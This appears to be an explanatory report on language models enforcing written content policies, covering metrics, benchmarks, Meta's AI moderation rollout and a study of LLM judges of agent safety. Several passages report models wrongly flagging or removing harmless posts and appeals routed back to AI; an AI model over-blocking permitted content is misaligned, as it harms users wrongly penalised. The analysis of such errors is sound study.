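# Consistency and appeal when language models enforce written policies on people

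## How a language model applies a written policy to a person, and how agreement is measured

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online service against the service's written rules and acting on posts that break them. The action can range from a warning label to the loss of an account. Large platforms long split this work between paid human reviewers and software trained on those reviewers' past decisions. A newer approach is to give the rules to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of writing that can follow instructions in ordinary language, and ask it whether a post breaks them.

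Consistency and appeal then matter a great deal to the person who wrote the post. Consistency means that the same conduct gets the same answer regardless of how the rule is phrased or which model applies it. Appeal is the chance to have a wrong answer reversed.

### From policy to verdict

Take an invented rule of thirty words:

> **Harassment.** We remove posts that insult or threaten a named private person. We do not remove criticism of someone's public work, or joking between people who clearly know each other.

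And an invented post: "Dana, your sourdough is a war crime and I hope they put you on trial."

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the older pipeline from inside the music company Spotify. Policy staff first expand the rule into guidelines for annotators, who label many posts as violating or not. Engineers then train a classifier on these labelled posts, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. When the post about Dana arrives, the classifier returns a score, say 0.83, and if the engineers have set the cut-off at 0.80, the post comes down.

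OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier is never given the rule itself. It is trained only on labelled posts and infers a boundary from what the bad ones have in common. If those posts included few affectionate insults, the post by Dana's friend is taken down, and nobody can point to the clause responsible. Changing the rule is also slow, because somebody has to relabel the posts and retrain the classifier, and Palla and colleagues note that relabelling old data is often impractical.

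Palla and colleagues named the newer method policy-as-prompt. It means giving a language model the text of a policy as an instruction and asking it to apply that text to a case, with no training on labelled examples. Software assembles a single block of text, the prompt, from a short instruction, the thirty words above, the post, and a request to answer "violates" or "does not violate". Some prompts also include a few sample posts with the right answers. The model returns its answer, called the verdict, perhaps with a reason. Ordinary code then acts on the verdict by hiding the post, adding a strike to the author's account, or putting the case in a queue for a human reviewer.

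If the platform drops the exception for joking, someone deletes nine words from the prompt and the new rule applies to the next post. This speed is the main attraction of putting the policy in a prompt. Palla and colleagues observe that it is hard to know whether a prompt conveys what the policy's writers meant, and that checking usually means comparing the model's verdicts with human ones. Human labels are therefore still needed, but for testing instead of training. A prompt is also more vulnerable to a single mistake, because one badly chosen phrase can affect every case, whereas one annotator's misreading is averaged out across a large set of labelled posts.

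Real policies are also much longer than thirty words. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted the words in four platforms' policies, separating the short descriptions of each forbidden category from the reasons behind them and the detailed enforcement rules.

| Platform | Total words | Enforcement details | Category descriptions | Rationale |
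|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26,298 | 21,288 | 1,854 | 3,156 |
| TikTok | 10,643 | 5,840 | 2,810 | 1,993 |
| X | 9,412 | 6,321 | 423 | 2,668 |
| Bluesky | 3,014 | 1,198 | 242 | 1,574 |

Meta's policy text would take a person well over an hour and a half to read once. Published policies may also be incomplete. Bluesky does not disclose the rules its human moderators follow, so for the enforcement details Majumdar and colleagues used the rules of Hive, the outside service that automates several of Bluesky's labels. Someone accused under a policy may therefore be arguing from a different document than the one used to decide the case.

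### Models built to take a policy as input

Any general chatbot can do the job described above, but several developers have trained models specifically for it. These models differ from the usual guard model, a smaller model trained to label text as safe or unsafe under a list of harms fixed in advance.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in two sizes, with weights that anyone may download and modify. It takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion and its written reasoning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes it as text-only, with a setting for how much reasoning it does on each case. It is a public version of an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. The model departs slightly from the definition of policy-as-prompt because it learned how to apply policies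 in general from labelled examples, but a developer with a new policy doesn't need to supply any.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model's reasoning is slow and expensive. Internally, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to flag content that needs a closer look, then runs Safety Reasoner on that content. In some recent launches, safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computing. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) provides ready-made policies on teenagers' safety, written as prompts for the model, so a small developer can paste them in instead of writing its own.

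CoPE, from the start-up Zentropi, is far smaller, at 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and answers in under a fifth of a second on a data-centre chip. It takes a policy and a text and outputs 0 or 1. A model asked about hate speech might ignore the policy and go by what usually counts as hateful. To prevent this, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (*CoPE*, 2025) wrote policies that contradict each other, from very permissive to very strict, and trained the model on the same texts with opposite labels. The model could then get the labels right only by using the words of the policy it was given.

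This works only where the policy settles the case. Chakrabarti and colleagues kept revising each policy until two differently worded versions produced nearly the same labels, and they left out criteria that depend on facts outside the text or on the author's intentions. The rule about Dana would probably fail on both counts, since "clearly know each other" depends on something the post doesn't contain. Many real rules have the same problem. CoPE also outputs only a digit, so anyone who wants to appeal has no reasoning to dispute.

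### Meta's plan of March 2026

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has announced the largest move in this direction. On March 19, 2026, Meta (2026) said that over the next few years it would use "more advanced AI systems" for enforcement across its apps and rely less on outside vendors. It did not say what kind of AI, but Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the tools are built on large language models, and named Accenture among the firms that have supplied human moderators.

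Meta says that in early tests its systems found and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and cut user reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. It says they also caught twice as much violating sexual solicitation as the review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. After wider testing, according to Meta, one system reduced views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. Meta also described one case in which a system recognised an account takeover from a combination of innocent-looking changes, and another involving a fake shop that used a real sporting-goods logo. It plans to expand coverage from around 80 languages to those spoken by 98% of people online.

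Meta's companion page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), sets out the conditions for the rollout. Meta compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and says it will switch to "AI-first enforcement" only once the technology has consistently beaten existing systems in all its tests. Meta's rules, the Community Standards, stay the same. People write the policies, evaluate the systems, and still make the most complex and consequential decisions, such as the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and decisions about reports to law enforcement.

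That short list does not include ordinary removals. If Meta takes down a post, its author "can still appeal", but the company does not promise that a person will decide the appeal. In the same announcement, Meta launched an AI support assistant that explains why content was removed, lists the options for appeal and tracks the result, so a user may deal with software at that stage too.

In June 2026, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review, and that Meta planned to reach nine in ten for some content types by the end of the year. According to the article, the models made 13% fewer errors than people in Meta's internal tests and found 10% more violations. Some employees complained that the rollout was too fast, that the models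 had blocked harmless content, and that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta rejects the criticism. The article also reports that Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so its system may combine the two pipelines rather than use policy-as-prompt alone.

Accounts conflict on who hears appeals. According to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese report on the same Financial Times story, human reviewers usually handle them. A month later, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often through more AI. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's March commitment on disabled accounts. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, has since taken public comments on language models in moderation, including CyberWell's *Respecting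 Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*.

### Six numbers from one table

"Fewer errors" can mean several things, and the same model can look superb or mediocre depending on the measure. Suppose human reviewers and a model check the same 1,000 posts. The reviewers find 27 violations, the model flags 33 posts, and 18 posts appear on both lists. These counts are invented to fit the precision and recall that Majumdar and colleagues report for their best model on randomly chosen Bluesky posts.

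| | People: violation | People: no violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| Model does not flag | 9 | 958 | 967 |
| Total | 27 | 973 | 1,000 |

The verdict is scored against the human decision, which is called the reference label. If the reviewers are right, the base rate, or the share of posts that violate the policy, is 2.7%.

Raw agreement is the share of posts on which the two sides match, which here is (18 + 958) / 1,000, or 97.6%. That is only 0.3 percentage points higher than the 97.3% a program would reach by never flagging anything.

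Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations according to the reference label, here 18 / 33 = 0.55. Recall is the share of all violations that the model flags, here 18 / 27 = 0.67. By that label, 15 of the 33 people whose posts the model flagged had broken no rule, so precision is the first measure to check when considering appeals.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and here it is 2 × 18 / (33 + 27) = 0.60. The harmonic mean is low if either one is low. A model that flagged all 1,000 posts would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.027, so its F1 would be about 0.05. F1 leaves out the 958 posts that both sides passed. It also weights missed violations and wrongful flags equally, which is a value judgment that a suspended user may disagree with.

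Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would give, with 1 as perfect and 0 as chance level. To estimate chance, keep each side's rate of flagging and imagine that both hand out their flags blindly. They would both flag a post with probability 0.027 × 0.033 = 0.0009, and both pass it with probability 0.973 × 0.967 = 0.9409. Chance agreement is therefore 0.9418. Kappa is the agreement achieved above that level, divided by the most that was achievable:

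(0.976 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) = 0.59

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with another idea of chance. The statistician Kilem Gwet's reasoning was that judges guess only on hard cases, and that when nearly everything falls into one category, few cases can have been hard. With two categories, AC1 takes the average flagging rate, here 3%, and sets chance agreement at 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0582. The result is

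(0.976 − 0.0582) / (1 − 0.0582) = 0.97

Kappa is 0.59 and AC1 is 0.97 for the same thousand posts because kappa's chance term includes most of the agreement on harmless posts and AC1's includes little of it. AC1 is useful when violations are rare because small changes can then move kappa a lot. If the two lists shared 15 posts instead of 18, kappa would fall to 0.48 while AC1 would barely change. But the program that never flags anything gets a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.97, which matches the working model's AC1 to two decimals. When violations are rare, a high AC1 is therefore almost no evidence that a model can find them.

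The base rate does a lot of this work. Keep the model exactly as it is, catching two thirds of violations and wrongly flagging about 1.5% of harmless posts, and change only how common violations are:

| Base rate | Raw agreement | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.6% | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 2.7% | 97.6% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
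| 0.1% | 98.4% | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.98 |

The top row is roughly what a test set looks like when researchers balance it between good and bad posts. The bottom row is realistic for a single rule on a big platform: Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram at 0.09% to 0.11%. Down there, 96 of every 100 flags would hit someone innocent, while raw agreement and AC1 are at their highest. (One hopes no platform would let that model remove posts unsupervised.)

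Meta reports, under the name "enforcement precision", that it incorrectly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced in a quarter. This figure divides wrongful removals by all content. In the worked table, the same calculation gives 15 / 1,000, or 1.5%, although precision is 0.55. A large share of removals can therefore be wrong even when wrongful removals are a tiny share of all content, and 0.1% of a hundred billion pieces is still a hundred million. In its March announcement, Meta also claims "60% fewer mistakes" without giving the number of cases or the denominator.

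Any error in the reference labels also carries over into all of these measures. For the Bluesky posts, two of the researchers labelled everything and a third settled disputes. The first two agreed with a kappa of 0.81, which is good, but none of the labels came from professional moderators. CoPE's labels came largely from an AI tool, and people reviewed the cases where two wordings of a policy gave different results. The standard can change even within one company. Instagram's nudity figure had been 0.06% to 0.07% a quarter earlier, and Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work. Meta is now starting to use AI to help measure prevalence too. If similar models both enforce the rules and measure the violations, a mistake they share won't show up in either set of figures.

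### Right, stable, correctable

Every number so far concerns whether a verdict is right, meaning that it matches the reference label. A separate question is whether the verdict is stable, meaning that it survives changes that should not affect it, such as a rewording of the policy that keeps its meaning. A flip is a change of verdict on the same case after such a change. Jitter is the rate at which verdicts change when the identical prompt is run again. Neither shows up in the worked table. On a second run, the model might again flag 33 posts, 18 of them correctly, but with the other 15 from different innocent people than before, and all six scores would be the same.

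Two different models could have identical tables in this way, which is called predictive multiplicity. Together they would wrongly flag between 15 and 30 people, and the platform's choice of model would determine which of them got into trouble.

Stability doesn't guarantee correctness either. The program that never flags anything gives the same verdict every time, even when there is a violation. Neither property determines whether a wrong verdict can be corrected after someone complains. The usual statistic for correction is the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, which covers only the people who appealed.

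If an appeal sends the same post and policy back to the same model, a perfectly stable model will repeat its mistake. An unstable model might reverse the mistake by chance, but it would also clear some real harassers that way. Dana's friend needs a way to add the fact that the two of them have baked together for years, and a reviewer, human or machine, who can change the decision because of it.

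## Benchmarks that compare models with human reviewers

The simplest way to test a language model as a moderator is to give it a policy and a set of posts that people have already judged, then count how often its verdicts match theirs. OpenAI did this when it proposed GPT-4 for content moderation in August 2023, and reported that the model's labels were about as good as those of lightly trained moderators and worse than those of experienced ones. *Watch Your Language*, by Kumar and colleagues, followed with a larger test on Reddit rules and toxic comments. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, by Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), says in a summary that the commercial models of that period judged 70% to 73% of the toxic and harmless comments correctly.

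Those models are long out of date, but the method is still in use. Its results depend heavily on which posts are included and who judged them.

### ModerationBench

Majumdar and colleagues built their test, ModerationBench, from posts on the social network Bluesky, where anyone can download the posts and the labels that its moderation service attaches to them. They collected 1.14 billion posts from March to December 2025, along with 11.9 million labels, and assembled four sets of 1,000 posts. Many of the posts include images.

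| Set | Contents | Unsafe by the reference label |
|---|---|---|
| Random | An even sample of all posts | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that most resemble the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts by verified news, science, academic, government and non-profit accounts | 0% |

Hive's software applies six of Bluesky's nine labels, the ones for sexual material, gore and self-harm. Human moderators apply the other three: rude, intolerance and threat.

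The two researchers who labelled the posts followed Bluesky's label definitions, after a trial run on 100 posts in which they wrote rules for difficult cases. They considered each post's text and images together, but not the surrounding conversation or linked pages. They disagreed on 314 of the 4,000 posts (a kappa of 0.813), and the third researcher decided 293 of those.

Each model was then given the policy at four levels of detail: the label descriptions alone, the descriptions with the rationale, the descriptions with the enforcement details, and all three together. With the descriptions alone, the models flagged far more random posts than the human reviewers had. Adding the enforcement details roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%, probably because those details contain the exceptions for each label. A model told only that "crude language and disrespectful comments"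 are rude may flag a post just because it contains a swear word.

Claude Sonnet wrote some of ModerationBench's policy points from Hive's documentation, so the benchmark tests how well models apply a plausible reconstruction of Bluesky's rules.

The results with the full policy are below, as precision / recall / F1. Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6 are commercial models from Google and OpenAI. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 are open-weight, so a platform can run them on its own machines.

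| System | Random | Moderated | Near-moderated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 / 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.88 / 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.80 / 0.87 / 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 / 0.67 / 0.52 | 0.87 / 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.88 / 0.81 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 / 0.62 / 0.52 | 0.88 / 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.72 / 0.84 / 0.77 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 / 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.87 / 0.98 / 0.92 | 0.72 / 0.86 / 0.79 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 / 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 1.00 / 0.91 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

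The scores on moderated posts are almost uninformative, because about 84% of those posts are unsafe and a program that flags everything would get an F1 of 0.91, which is Bluesky's score. The near-moderated set is more informative, since flagging everything there would give an F1 of only 0.51. Bluesky scores zero on this set by design, because it contains only posts that Bluesky did not moderate. None of the four models flagged any post in the safe set, but those posts come from universities and government agencies, so they are an easy test of whether a model flags too much.

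The random posts come closest to what a platform actually handles. On these, Gemini 3.5's F1 is nearly three times that of Bluesky's system.

### The same result on a million posts

A million posts like the random ones would contain about 27,000 violations. Applying each system's precision and recall to them gives these counts, rounded to the nearest thousand:

| System | Flags | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed violations |
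|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 33,000 | 18,000 | 15,000 | 9,000 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 38,000 | 17,000 | 21,000 | 10,000 |
| Gemma 4 | 43,000 | 18,000 | 25,000 | 9,000 |
| GPT-5.6 | 51,000 | 16,000 | 35,000 | 11,000 |
| Bluesky's own system | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 24,000 |

Bluesky gets about 3.7 million posts a day, judging by the rate at which Majumdar and colleagues collected them. Gemini 3.5 would wrongly flag around 56,000 of those.

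Whether that improves on Bluesky's system depends on what a flag does. If a flag sends the post to a human reviewer, Gemini 3.5 finds six times as many violations, and the reviewer dismisses a little under half of the flagged posts. If a flag removes the post, Bluesky's cautious system wrongly removes far fewer people's posts. F1 weights missed violations and false flags equally, so it can't show which system is better for a given use.

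The estimates are also less certain than they look, because the random set has only 27 unsafe posts and Bluesky's perfect precision is based on about three flags. Gemini 3.5's 95% intervals, which account only for sampling error, are 0.48 to 0.81 for recall and 0.38 to 0.70 for precision. At 33,000 flags per million posts, that precision range means about 10,000 to 20,000 wrong flags.

Cost is a further obstacle. Running Gemini 3.5 over the benchmark cost between $26 and $49, depending on how much of the policy the prompt included. At the higher rate, reviewing a million posts would cost about $12,000, which helps explain why OpenAI puts cheaper classifiers in front of its reasoning model.

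### Past cases instead of rules

Majumdar and colleagues also tried replacing the rationale and enforcement details with precedents. They gave the models ten posts that Bluesky had previously moderated under each label, plus ten safe posts. They picked the ten at random, or took the posts most typical of the label or most similar to the post under review.

Typical examples worked best. With them, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.59, about the same as with the written policy. Gemma 4's recall rose from 0.67 to 0.92, but its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31. With examples, Gemma 4 also ran about six times slower, and the commercial models cost roughly three times as much.

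Examples similar to the post under review made the models worse, because they started flagging too many posts, often as rude. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, got the opposite result on a text-only version of ModerationBench, with captions in place of the images. They tested Jev, a model that reads instructions like a language model but returns a fixed choice or a probability instead of writing an answer. Showing it the five most similar judged posts raised its accuracy from 84.4% to 87.4% and its F1 from 0.72 to 0.80. (They pooled the four sets, so 30% of the posts were unsafe, and the 0.80 isn't comparable with Gemini 3.5's 0.60.)

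The choice of examples probably explains the difference. In the first experiment, the model received up to ninety violations that resembled the post it was judging and ten safe posts, from official accounts, that did not. Jev received similar posts that might carry either label. A platform that gives a model its past removals but not its reinstatements may well get the same result as the first experiment.

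### Guard models and commercial filters

Guard models did much worse than general ones. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained to check chatbot prompts and responses. Using its own list of harms, it flagged 15% of the posts in the safe set, and its F1 on random posts was 0.14. Replacing the list with Bluesky's policy raised the F1 to 0.24, compared with 0.44 for Llama 4, the general model Meta built it from.

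A fixed list of harms can't be the whole explanation. Mistral trained its guard model, Shieldstral, to accept different policies, but the model flagged 34% of random posts, and 93% of those flags were wrong. At that rate, it would wrongly flag more than 300,000 of every million posts. Mistral's general model scored an F1 of 0.35, compared with 0.13 for Shieldstral.

Mou and Wu (2026), in *CHAIRO*, found a similar gap on another moderation dataset, where the older Llama Guard 3 averaged an F1 of 0.40 and six general models averaged between 0.68 and 0.80.

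Many sites buy moderation as a service instead. These services usually score text on categories defined by the vendor, so they are among the tools that policy-as-prompt would replace. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five of them, one each from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft and two from different parts of Google. The researchers sent more than five million queries in 2024, using four public datasets that they balanced between hateful and harmless text.

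Each service's error rates varied widely between datasets. Amazon's service wrongly flagged 7.5% of the harmless comments in Civil Comments, where comments are fairly long and explicit, but 44% of the harmless posts in HateXplain, where posts are short. All five services wrongly flagged more than 40% of the harmless posts in HateXplain. On ToxiGen, where the hate speech contains no slurs or obvious keywords, Google's Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless sentences but missed 75% of the hateful ones.

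An average accuracy figure also doesn't show whether errors affect some groups more than others. Google's other service called 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people toxic, when only 200 were. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often reacted to the name of a group, such as "black", and tended to flag people who were arguing against hate speech or using slurs their own group had reclaimed. The vendors may have improved their products since 2024.

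### Models trained to apply a policy

The small model CoPE did better in its developers' own tests. Chakrabarti and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model, on posts and policies they had kept out of CoPE's training. The table again gives precision / recall / F1.

| Type of content | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.89 / 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.78 / 0.87 |
| Hate speech, outside benchmark (Ethos) | 0.80 / 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.91 / 0.78 / 0.84 |
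| Toxic speech | 0.93 / 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.64 / 0.89 / 0.75 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 / 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.95 / 0.72 / 0.82 |
| Self-harm | 0.83 / 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.93 / 0.88 |
| Harassment | 0.69 / 0.78 / 0.73 | 1.00 / 0.17 / 0.30 |

Most of these tests give CoPE an advantage because they use policies that its developers had already revised to remove ambiguity, and most of the labels came from the same GPT-4-based tool that labelled its training data. On Ethos, a benchmark built by others, CoPE ties with GPT-4o, and two guard models score within two points of both.

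Harassment was the hardest category. About three in ten of CoPE's harassment flags were wrong. GPT-4o wrongly flagged nothing, but it missed five out of six violations. Chakrabarti and colleagues don't know whether the labels or the category itself caused the poor results.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results that look much worse. Each model had to judge each text under several policies at once, and OpenAI counted it as correct only if every verdict matched. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct 46.3% of the time, the smaller one 43.6%, OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner 52.2%, and GPT-5 in its thinking mode 43.2%.

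The 46.3% figure is low partly because a model has to be right on every policy. If errors were independent, it would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each of five policies, or about 93% on each of ten. But real enforcement has a similar requirement, since a policy has many clauses and a post has to pass all of them.

Scores are higher on simpler public tests. Both versions reached an F1 of 0.83 on a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022, and about 0.80 on ToxicChat, a collection of questions to a chatbot. The special training added only 2.5 to 4.2 points over the ordinary gpt-oss models. In an outside test in *PAM* (2025), the smaller version averaged 0.81 over seven benchmarks, with scores from 0.69 to 0.93. Those benchmarks mostly concern what people ask AI systems and how the systems respond, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models judge posts on a social network.

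A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure whether the model found the right rule. Mazzoni and Failla cite results from PluRule, a benchmark that pairs Reddit comments that broke a community rule with comments from the same discussions that didn't. The model must name the broken rule or answer that there was none. Always answering "no rules broken" scores 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 54% to 58%, depending on how much it reasoned and how much of the discussion it was given. When given only the comment, it named the right rule for about 40% of the violating comments and wrongly flagged about 31% of the non-violating ones.

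Given all 41 of Facebook's hate-speech policies in the test, Jev recognised 98% of the violating sentences as violations but picked the right policy for only 28%. Adding five similar cases raised the latter figure to 54%. People who appeal have to answer the rule named in the notice, so naming the wrong rule is a problem for them even when the removal is correct.

### A better score on the same network

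Chou and colleagues tested seven models on Bluesky posts in February 2026, and their results look far better than ModerationBench's. They used at least 520 posts for each of the labels rude, intolerant and threat, plus posts that Bluesky hadn't labelled. All were text-only posts in English, and none were replies. The prompt gave a one-sentence definition of the label.

The models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84% to 98% of the posts, and on 84% to 91% for rudeness. Two of the researchers also judged the rudeness posts, and their judgments and Bluesky's matched each other 83% to 92% of the time. On rudeness, then, the models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Three of the models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and they did about as well as the large commercial models.

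The errors differed by label. Where all three human judgments agreed, the models caught 95% to 98% of the rude posts and correctly passed 91% to 96% of the others. For intolerance and threats, they passed 98% to 100% of the harmless posts, but most models missed many more violations. A separate filter accounted for some of the success of the models that ran on Microsoft's cloud. In the threat test, it blocked 255 to 324 prompts per model, and the researchers counted each block as a "yes".

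The scores are probably high mainly because of the mix of posts. About 40% of the posts in the rudeness test were labelled rude. Of the 4.3 million ordinary posts the researchers started with, Bluesky had labelled 26 as rude. Bluesky surely misses a lot of rude posts, but if nearly all of those 4.3 million were harmless, a model that wrongly flags 4% to 9% of harmless posts would flag about 170,000 to 390,000 of them.

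On ModerationBench, Gemini 3.5 wrongly flagged only about 1.5% of harmless posts. The prompts may partly explain this low rate, because the enforcement details in them reduced flagging considerably.

### Who decides what is correct

Public benchmarks seldom contain the decisions of trained moderators, because platforms rarely release them. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) is an exception, which uses the public logs of volunteer moderators in 24 Reddit communities.

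| Test | Who made the reference labels | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues, random posts | Two of the researchers, and a third for disputes | F1 0.60 |
| Chou and colleagues, rudeness | Bluesky's moderators | 91% agreement |
| Chakrabarti and colleagues, own sets | An AI tool, with corrections by the developers | F1 0.91 (hate speech) |
| OpenAI, several policies at once | Unnamed makers of a "golden set" | 52.2% exact match |
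| Hartmann and colleagues | Mostly the annotators of four public datasets | 92% accuracy (Amazon, Civil Comments) |
| Alipour and colleagues, undisputed cases | Volunteer Reddit moderators | Macro-F1 0.61 |

It isn't always clear that the moderators were people. Chou and colleagues inferred that Bluesky's were, because more than 80% of the labels appeared at least a day after the post, which would be odd for an automatic system.

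Researchers may judge as well as moderators do. They have more time, and the ModerationBench team worked from a shared set of written rules. But they have different information. The team rejected about 16% of the labels that Bluesky had applied, which Majumdar and colleagues take as a sign that Bluesky flags too much. They may be right, but a moderator who saw the whole conversation may also have known that a harmless-looking reply was the tenth insult in a row. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that labels from expert moderators would strengthen the benchmark, particularly for political and other subjective content.

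A company's claim that its model beats human reviewers depends on which reviewers it was compared with. In OpenAI's 2023 comparison, GPT-4 did as well as people with a little training but worse than people with a lot, so the same result could be reported as matching human reviewers or as falling short of them.

### When moderators disagree with each other

When human reviewers disagree with each other, no model can agree with all of them. This disagreement limits the score any model can get, and the limit is lowest where violations are rare.

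In ModerationBench, the two annotators agreed less on the random posts than the overall kappa of 0.813 suggests. That figure covers all four sets, including the safe posts, on which nobody disagreed. On the random posts, the annotators at first disagreed about 31, and the final labels marked only 27 as unsafe. Even if both annotators had flagged all 27 from the start, scoring one against the other would give an F1 of 2 × 27 / (2 × 27 + 31), or 0.64. If each had flagged 27 posts in total, the F1 would be 0.43. Gemini 3.5's F1 of 0.60 therefore seems similar to what another human annotator would score.

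The team discussed the hard cases, so the final labels are better than either annotator's first attempt, and a model could in principle score well above 0.64. But a different team might have settled those cases differently, so a model that agreed perfectly with the final labels would partly be reproducing the habits of three researchers. Majumdar and colleagues also had two of the team choose the better decision on posts where two models had disagreed, and the two agreed with a kappa of only 0.27.

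Alipour and colleagues studied disagreement among moderators of real communities. Their logs cover five years and 4.3 million approvals and removals, all from before the release of ChatGPT. They call a case disputed if at least two moderators took conflicting actions on the same post or comment. Disputed cases made up 13.5% of all actions.

In many of these disputes, people were correcting crude software. One filter removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren", which was on a list used to enforce a ban on transgender topics. The paper's figures for the share of disputes that involved only humans are hard to reconcile. By one count, 54% of the disputed actions came from cases with only human moderators. By another, 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a person, and 8% began and ended with people. Disagreement between humans could therefore account for between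 1% and 7% of all actions.

Both figures probably understate how often moderators would disagree, because the "undisputed" cases include every case that only one moderator looked at, and a second might have decided differently. However, the communities volunteered to publish their logs, and many deal with politics or other controversial subjects, so they may be more quarrelsome than most.

Moderators tend to disagree when the answer depends on what somebody meant. Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases and 5% of the undisputed ones, and harassment, hate speech and brigading (when users of one community descend on another) were also more common among the disputes. Formatting rules and spam caused few disputes.

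Alipour and colleagues then gave six language models each community's description and rules and asked whether a comment should stay. They scored the answers against the last action in the log, using macro-F1, which averages the F1 for removals and the F1 for approvals. About half of the cases had ended in removal, so guessing would score around 0.50. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had handled without dispute and 0.51 on cases where they had disagreed. All six models were small or medium-sized, and stronger ones might do better. But even a stronger model couldn't consider context missing from the prompt, such as a history between two users.

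The model did better, at 0.59, on disputes that involved a bot, most of which were cases where a person had reversed a filter's removal. It might therefore be useful for a first look at appeals against keyword filters. It would be less useful for appeals on which two experienced moderators would disagree, because its verdicts in such cases were close to chance. In the disputes between people, the moderator who reversed a decision had served an average of 51 days longer than the one who made it.

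## Experiments that reword the policy

Each benchmark score depends on the wording of the policy in the prompt. Policy staff often reword rules to make them shorter or clearer, and they don't expect this to change who gets suspended. Researchers can test whether it does by keeping the case the same and changing only the text of the policy.

The check needs both rewordings that keep the rule's meaning and rewordings that change it. In the earlier example of the harassment rule and the post about Dana's sourdough, the platform could move the exceptions to the front, so that the rule first allows criticism of public work and joking between friends, and then forbids all other insults and threats against a named private person. The verdict should stay the same because the rule still means the same thing. The platform could also relax the rule to cover only serious threats. Some verdicts should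 then change, but only from "violates" to "does not violate".

A model has to pass both halves to show that it applies the policy in its prompt. If it ignored the policy, it would do perfectly on the first half, because no rewording could affect its verdicts. A model that answered at random would change many verdicts in the second half, but in both directions.

### How the policy-invariance study worked

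Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran both halves of this test. They had language models judge AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as sending emails or publishing web pages. Each model received a written safety policy and a record of what an agent had done, and output "safe" or "unsafe".

Under the policy's six rules, an agent acted unsafely if it helped with something illegal, facilitated fraud, gave instructions that could enable harm, shared user data without authorization, failed to refuse a clearly unethical request, or did something consequential that the user had not verified. Another model, GPT-5.4-thinking, wrote five kinds of rewrite. The examples below start from the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization."

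| Rewrite | Example | Should verdicts change? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | "Private information must not be shared by the agent unless authorization has been verified." | No |
| Synonyms | "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent." | No |
| Placement of exceptions | A sentence allowing authorized sharing, then one calling all other sharing a violation | No |
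| Weaker obligation | "The agent should avoid sharing private information without reasonable indication of authorization." | Possibly |
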